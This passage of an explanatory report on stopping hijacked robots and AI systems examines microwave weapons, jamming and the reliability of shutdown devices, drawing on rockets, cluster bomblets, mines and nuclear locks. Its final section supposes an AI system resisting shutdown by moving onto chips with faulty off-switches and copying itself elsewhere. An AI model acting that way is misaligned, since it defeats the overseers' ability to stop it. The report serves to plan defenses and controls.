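But the Army is still pursuing microwave weapons. By June it was testing one of its own, called Honey Badger. It has also agreed to pay ThinKom up to $46 million for up to four mobile prototypes, with field tests from 2027, according to Defense Daily's *ThinKom Nabs Army Award To Begin Testing Prototype High-Power Microwave*. Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps ordered a vehicle-mounted weapon from Epirus in August. Both services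 are still testing or buying very few of these weapons.

### Why a robot is harder to stop than a drone

A quadcopter is unusually easy to stop by disrupting its electronics. It stays in the air only because its computer adjusts the motors many times a second, so a brief interruption can make it crash, and the fall may disable it. A wheeled robot might stand still for a minute after the same interruption, then restart and drive on. The published trials can't show whether it would recover, because a crashed drone looks much the same whether the microwaves burned out its circuits or only disrupted them temporarily.

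Epirus says Leonidas permanently damages the electronics of fiber-optic drones. If it does the same to ground robots, they wouldn't be able to restart. But larger robots may have metal bodies that block more of the beam, and they can be much heavier than the drones the Army had in mind. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey weighed more than twice as much as those drones.

Robots also have more cover than drones over a test range. In a city, a robot can go behind a bus, around a corner or into a basement, whether or not it is trying to escape. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 review listed hitting targets outside the line of sight among the problems that developers of beam weapons still had to solve.

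DE&S's *Cutting-edge drone killer radio wave weapon developing at pace* makes the strongest official claim about ground machines. It says the British weapon can engage threats on land, at sea and in the air, and can make enemy vehicles "stop in their tracks". That may well be true of some vehicles, but the trial the ministry described in 2025 was against drones only.

Even a successful hit from a microwave weapon may not leave the machine in a safe state, so the weapon makes most sense when letting the machine keep running would be more dangerous than making it crash.

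### How much ground they could cover

RAND's Vermeer doubted that microwave attacks could work worldwide. He based this on what he calls an "initial, cursory examination", but simple arithmetic suggests he was right.

A weapon with a range of 1 kilometer in every direction covers about 3 square kilometers. San Francisco has about 121 square kilometers of land, so covering it would take at least 39 weapons, even if the circles fit together perfectly and no buildings blocked them. At the price of the Army's latest pair, they would cost about $850 million. Mass production would presumably lower the price, and doubling the range would reduce the number to about ten. But one nuclear pulse exposes roughly 100,000 square kilometers to a strong field, about the same area that 32,000 of the 1-kilometer weapons could cover.

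Longer range is difficult because a beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance, each square meter of the target receives only a quarter of the energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that microwave weapons could affect a wider area than lasers, which is useful against swarms. It adds that many beam weapons need large vehicles or fixed sites, partly because of their power and cooling requirements.

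The area the robots occupy is a bigger obstacle than their number. A single pulse might be enough to stop 49 robots gathered in front of one weapon, but if each were in a different neighborhood, stopping them could require 49 weapons, or driving one weapon to each robot.

These weapons are therefore better at defending a place than at shutting down a fleet. A few of them could protect a power station or an airport from hijacked drones while engineers looked for the AI system behind the attack. They would be poorly suited to stopping an AI system in a data center, because the walls would weaken the beam and anyone who could park a large truck within a kilometer of the building could probably also send someone to switch off its breakers.

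### Danger to bystanders

Microwaves that don't hit their target keep going. If the target is a drone in the air, most of that energy goes into the sky, where the main concern is other aircraft, but a beam aimed at a robot in a street may continue into parked cars, traffic signals and people's homes.

Epirus's demonstration with two neighboring drones suggests that an operator can sometimes spare nearby electronics, at least on an open range. But Ross told DefenseScoop in August 2026 that the military still had to develop procedures for using these weapons "in a way that doesn't impede the critical functions of that base". A base commander can warn everyone on the site and switch off sensitive equipment, but that would be much harder for a city's police chief.

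Epirus also describes its beam as safe for people when used as intended, because it is non-ionizing: unlike X-rays, it cannot knock electrons out of atoms. That rules out one kind of injury, but the beam might still disrupt the electronics in a pacemaker or an insulin pump. There seem to be no published tests of these weapons near medical devices, and it would be reckless to use one close to a hospital without such tests.

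The evidence on the risk to aircraft is mostly about lasers. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found "minimal risk" to US airspace after a joint laser test in New Mexico. Microwaves affect an airliner's electronics very differently, so the FAA should seek a separate test for them.

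Two mistakes in February 2026 also involved lasers, but similar ones could easily happen with any weapon of this kind. Scoles recounts that US border officials near Fort Bliss, Texas, fired at what they took for a threatening drone, but it may have been a party balloon. They had not coordinated with the FAA, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the military shot down another suspicious object in Texas, which turned out to be a drone belonging to the same border agency. It would be even harder to tell a hijacked delivery robot from one of the same model that is working normally.

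Jamming causes less lasting harm than microwave weapons, but its effects can spread more widely. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation may also affect aircraft and ambulances, and one that blocks mobile networks can stop people from calling for help. In a city full of robotaxis, jamming might also cause a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

### A test on ground robots

A laboratory with no stake in the weapons could find out fairly quickly whether they work against robots. It would buy several common kinds of robot, including delivery robots, humanoids and a driverless car, and run them with their AI on board and no network connection. It would leave some as sold and add extra protection to others, without telling the weapon's crew which were which.

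The crew should fire at one robot at a time, from distances that the laboratory chooses and later publishes. If 60 separate shots at one kind of robot all succeeded, the true failure rate against that kind would probably be below 5%. Epirus's 61 drones only appear to meet that standard. Some robots should be moving, and some should be partly behind a parked car or inside a doorway.

Observers would then leave each robot alone for an hour. If it stayed down, police would have time to reach it and disconnect the battery. If most robots restarted within a minute, the weapon would do little more than pause them, and someone would still have to approach a dangerous machine.

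The laboratory should also place phones, traffic-signal controllers, hospital pumps and pacemakers beside and behind the target, and check them after every shot. It should then repeat the trial using a jammer, then a strong net, then a truck parked across the road. If the truck stopped nearly as many robots and left the pacemakers working, a police force would have little reason to spend $20 million on microwave weapons.

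## How reliable are devices built to shut down or destroy themselves?

Devices built to shut down or destroy themselves can fail much more often in real use than in tests. The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, failed about 1% of the time in a large Norwegian trial. According to King, Dullum and Østern's *M85* (2007), it failed about 10% to 12% of the time at three sites in Lebanon.

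An AI off-switch would also be hard to judge in advance, because people would rarely use it and it would have to work the first time. Off-switches for AI chips have no track record in emergencies, so the best evidence comes from rockets, munitions and nuclear weapons.

### Rockets that go off course

If a rocket threatens people on the ground, a flight termination system ends its flight, usually by breaking up the rocket or shutting down its engines. US military test ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. This means engineers should have enough evidence to be 95% confident that the system would fail no more than once in 1,000 uses.

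Proving 99.9% reliability by testing alone would take 2,995 successes in a row, because a system that worked exactly 99.9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a run that long. Blowing up about 3,000 rockets would be impractical, so a system meets the standard's requirement if engineers follow the prescribed design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight.

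The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for commercial launches and required operators to demonstrate a "predicted" reliability by analysis. The 0.999 is therefore a well-supported prediction rather than a measured success rate. FAA's *Legacy Regulations* lists the regulation among those removed in March 2026, when the agency moved all launch licensing to a newer set of rules (FAA, 2026).

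Many of the design rules are meant to stop one fault from disabling the whole termination system. A typical system has two copies of the important parts, each with its own power source and cables. Engineers mount the copies far apart and, where they can, in different orientations, so that the same shock is less likely to break both. A failure elsewhere in the rocket must not stop the termination system from working. Independent reviewers check the software, which must not contain hidden features. If a manufacturer stops making a component for more than three years, it must requalify the component.

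The FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) describes a lower reliability standard, 0.900 at 95% confidence, for systems on rockets whose failure would be less dangerous to the public. Twenty-nine successful tests in a row would be enough to show that a system meets this standard. Regulators could sensibly set lower standards for less dangerous robots too, since a warehouse cart that fails to stop on command is much less dangerous than a driverless truck with the same fault.

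#### Starship's 40 seconds

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket went off course after launching from Texas. The FAA (2023) wrote in a letter to the company that the rocket's automatic safety system issued a destruct command, but that the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". *Starship after the dust settles* (Foust) reports that Elon Musk put the delay at about 40 seconds. Fortune (2023), also citing Musk, says it was nearly a minute.

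Musk said the rocket needed more detonation cord to break up its tanks, particularly at high altitude. This suggests that the command got through and the explosives went off but were too weak to destroy the rocket quickly. A test that checked only whether the command reached the explosives could have missed the problem.

The Range Commanders Council's standard has a similar limitation. Under it, a delay of up to a quarter of a second is acceptable at most ranges, but this covers only the time from the command to the "termination action". A system could set off its explosives well within that limit and still leave the rocket intact for 40 seconds.

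The FAA closed its investigation with a list of 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system (FAA, 2023). Fortune reports that SpaceX has since upgraded the system.

A data center could have the same problem if every server acknowledged a halt order while the AI kept running. People testing an AI off-switch should therefore time how long the AI takes to stop computing. OpenAI's 35-second figure is close to this measurement because it is the time until the model's output stops.

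### Mines and bomblets that destroy themselves

Landmines can kill people long after a war ends, so *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) limits how long some of them may keep working. This treaty, usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The limit applies to anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery, and to those they lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas.

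No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it stop working when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both measures, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army laid 10,000 mines that only just met these limits, 1,000 would not have destroyed themselves after 30 days, and 10 would still work after 120 days.

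The backup in this example has to work in 99% of the mines that fail to destroy themselves. This is plausible because the backup relies on a battery running down, which requires no signal or moving part. But the treaty's limits apply to how armies design and build the mines, and mines that meet those limits may fail more often in a muddy field.

#### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is a good test of that worry. It is a bomblet from a cluster munition, so the mine limits don't apply to it, but its makers added a self-destruct mechanism for much the same reason. If the bomblet doesn't explode on impact, the mechanism should set it off soon afterward. King and colleagues describe the M85 as widely considered the best of its kind, and compare its claimed and measured failure rates:

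| Where the figure comes from | Share that failed to explode |
|---|---|
| Most manufacturers' and armies' claims | Under 1% |
| British commanders' assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian test, 2006 | 1.11% (104 of 9,408) |
| First site in Lebanon | At least 9.6% (19 of 196) |
| Second site in Lebanon | 11.5% (17 of 147) |
| Third site in Lebanon | 12.2% (6 of 49) |

Some sources give a "hazardous dud rate" of only 0.06%. This excludes unarmed duds, which were supposedly harmless. King and colleagues reject the distinction because tests showed that rough handling could arm such a dud and set it off.

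The researchers looked only at places where someone had already reported duds, so the average across Lebanon could be lower than 10%. But they counted 42 duds from the 392 bomblets at these three sites, and a 1% failure rate would have left about four. They also left out shells that hadn't opened properly. Including those would have raised the rate at the third site to 25%.

The conditions in Lebanon were also fairly favorable. The bomblets were in good condition, and professional soldiers fired them onto mostly hard ground. King and colleagues expect worse results from old stocks, stressed crews and soft or overgrown ground.

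Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* stands by the study and notes that even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in South Lebanon. The group's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* adds that no newer bomblet technology has disproved the findings. Norwegian People's Aid published the study and supports the ban on cluster munitions, so it isn't neutral. But one of the study's three authors was the chief scientist of Norway's defense research establishment, and the site counts are detailed enough for others to check.

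#### Why the tests missed it

The Norwegian test used 9,408 bomblets but provided very little evidence about the self-destruct mechanism. The bomblets landed on flat, hard gravel, and nearly all exploded on impact, so the mechanism had a chance to work in only 35 of them. It worked in 26 of those, or 74%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 85%.

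Without the self-destruct mechanism, the bomblets' failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%, so the mechanism prevented only about a fifth of the duds. This is mainly because most of the remaining duds had never armed, and the mechanism can't work until the bomblet is armed. It also uses the same detonator as the main fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both.

In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, which means both the main fuze and the backup had failed. When one fault, such as a bad detonator, causes both failures, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

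### Always and never

A shutdown device also has to avoid going off by accident. Under the FAA's draft guidance, a reliable system should end the flight when it must and should not destroy a rocket that is flying normally. The Range Commanders Council is more tolerant of accidental activation when nobody would get hurt. It forbids designs in which a single fault could set off the system and create an unacceptable danger, but lets a rocket's owner formally accept the risk of losing the mission.

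Nuclear weapons have the same two requirements in their most extreme form. A weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise, even in an accident or if a thief or disobedient officer tries to set it off. Specialists call this the "always/never" problem.

Publicly described designs keep a nuclear weapon inert unless it receives deliberate signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Damage should leave the weapon useless instead of setting it off. Locks that need a code, known in the United States as permissive action links, help prevent unauthorized use. But each lock could also block a legitimate order if someone loses the code or can't send it in time. Designers try to make the locks and communications reliable enough to keep that risk small. Outsiders can't judge how well they have succeeded, because the detailed reliability figures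 are secret.

People who care mostly about "always" may also weaken a lock after the designers have finished. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock codes to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. A data center manager tired of false alarms might be tempted to bypass an off-switch, so inspectors should check that the switch still works.

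A damaged nuclear weapon should do nothing. It is less clear whether an AI chip should stop or keep running when its off-switch fails, because either could cause harm.

### A million devices

Even very reliable off-switches leave many machines running if there are enough machines. Suppose officials order a million chips to stop and each chip's switch works 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 chips will keep running, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. If those 1,000 chips were close enough together to connect, they could run about 31 copies of Kimi K3, at 32 chips per copy.

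Now suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all the switches share a hidden flaw that makes them fail, and that they otherwise work perfectly. Each switch is still 99.9% reliable, and the average number of chips left running is still 1,000, but the actual number would be either zero or one million.

A flaw might also affect only some of the chips, such as those from one factory or with one software version. If it disabled the switch in 5% of the chips, 50,000 would keep running, enough for about 1,560 copies. Engineers can therefore infer very little about a whole fleet from the reliability of a single device unless they also know what the devices have in common.

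Shared flaws also make backups less useful. Two switches that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each switch's failures came from a cause that disabled both, they would fail together about once in 900 attempts. Engineers could gain more by removing that shared cause than by adding a third switch of the same kind.

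### What carries over to chips and robots

The M85 test shows why engineers should test a backup with the main system already disabled. Thousands of successful tests with the main system working may exercise the backup only a few times. For a data center, engineers would assume that the computers administrators normally use no longer work, then check whether staff can still stop the servers.

Owners should also regularly test machines that have been in service for a long time. King and colleagues quote Leon Springer, a US Army fuze specialist, as saying that no test "can adequately substitute for actual ageing". A robot's emergency stop, for example, might go unused for five years while dust and vibration wear it out.

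Backups are also more useful when they work in different ways. Two license servers running the same software could fail because of the same bug, even on different continents. The mine treaty's combination of a self-destruct mechanism and a part that runs out, such as a battery, is a better model. An operating license that expires is a bit like that battery. A hand-operated breaker would be a good backup to the license because the two have very little in common.

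Chips have a big advantage over munitions because people can stop and restart them. A company with 3,000 chips could test every off-switch in an afternoon and, if none failed, would have the number of successes needed to prove the rocket standard by testing alone. Each chip could also report whether it had stopped, and staff could try again or cut the power to any that hadn't. But 3,000 identical chips in one building might all pass and still share a flaw that appears only after a software update or network failure.

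The biggest difference is that munitions and rockets don't resist shutdown. A bomblet becomes a dud because of a bent part or soft ground, and it stays where it fell. An AI system might look for chips with faulty switches and move to them before the shutdown order came. The same 1,000 switches would fail, but their chips would be much more likely to be running the system officials wanted to stop, which could then copy itself elsewhere. Failure rates from tests in which nothing resists shutdown are therefore a best case.
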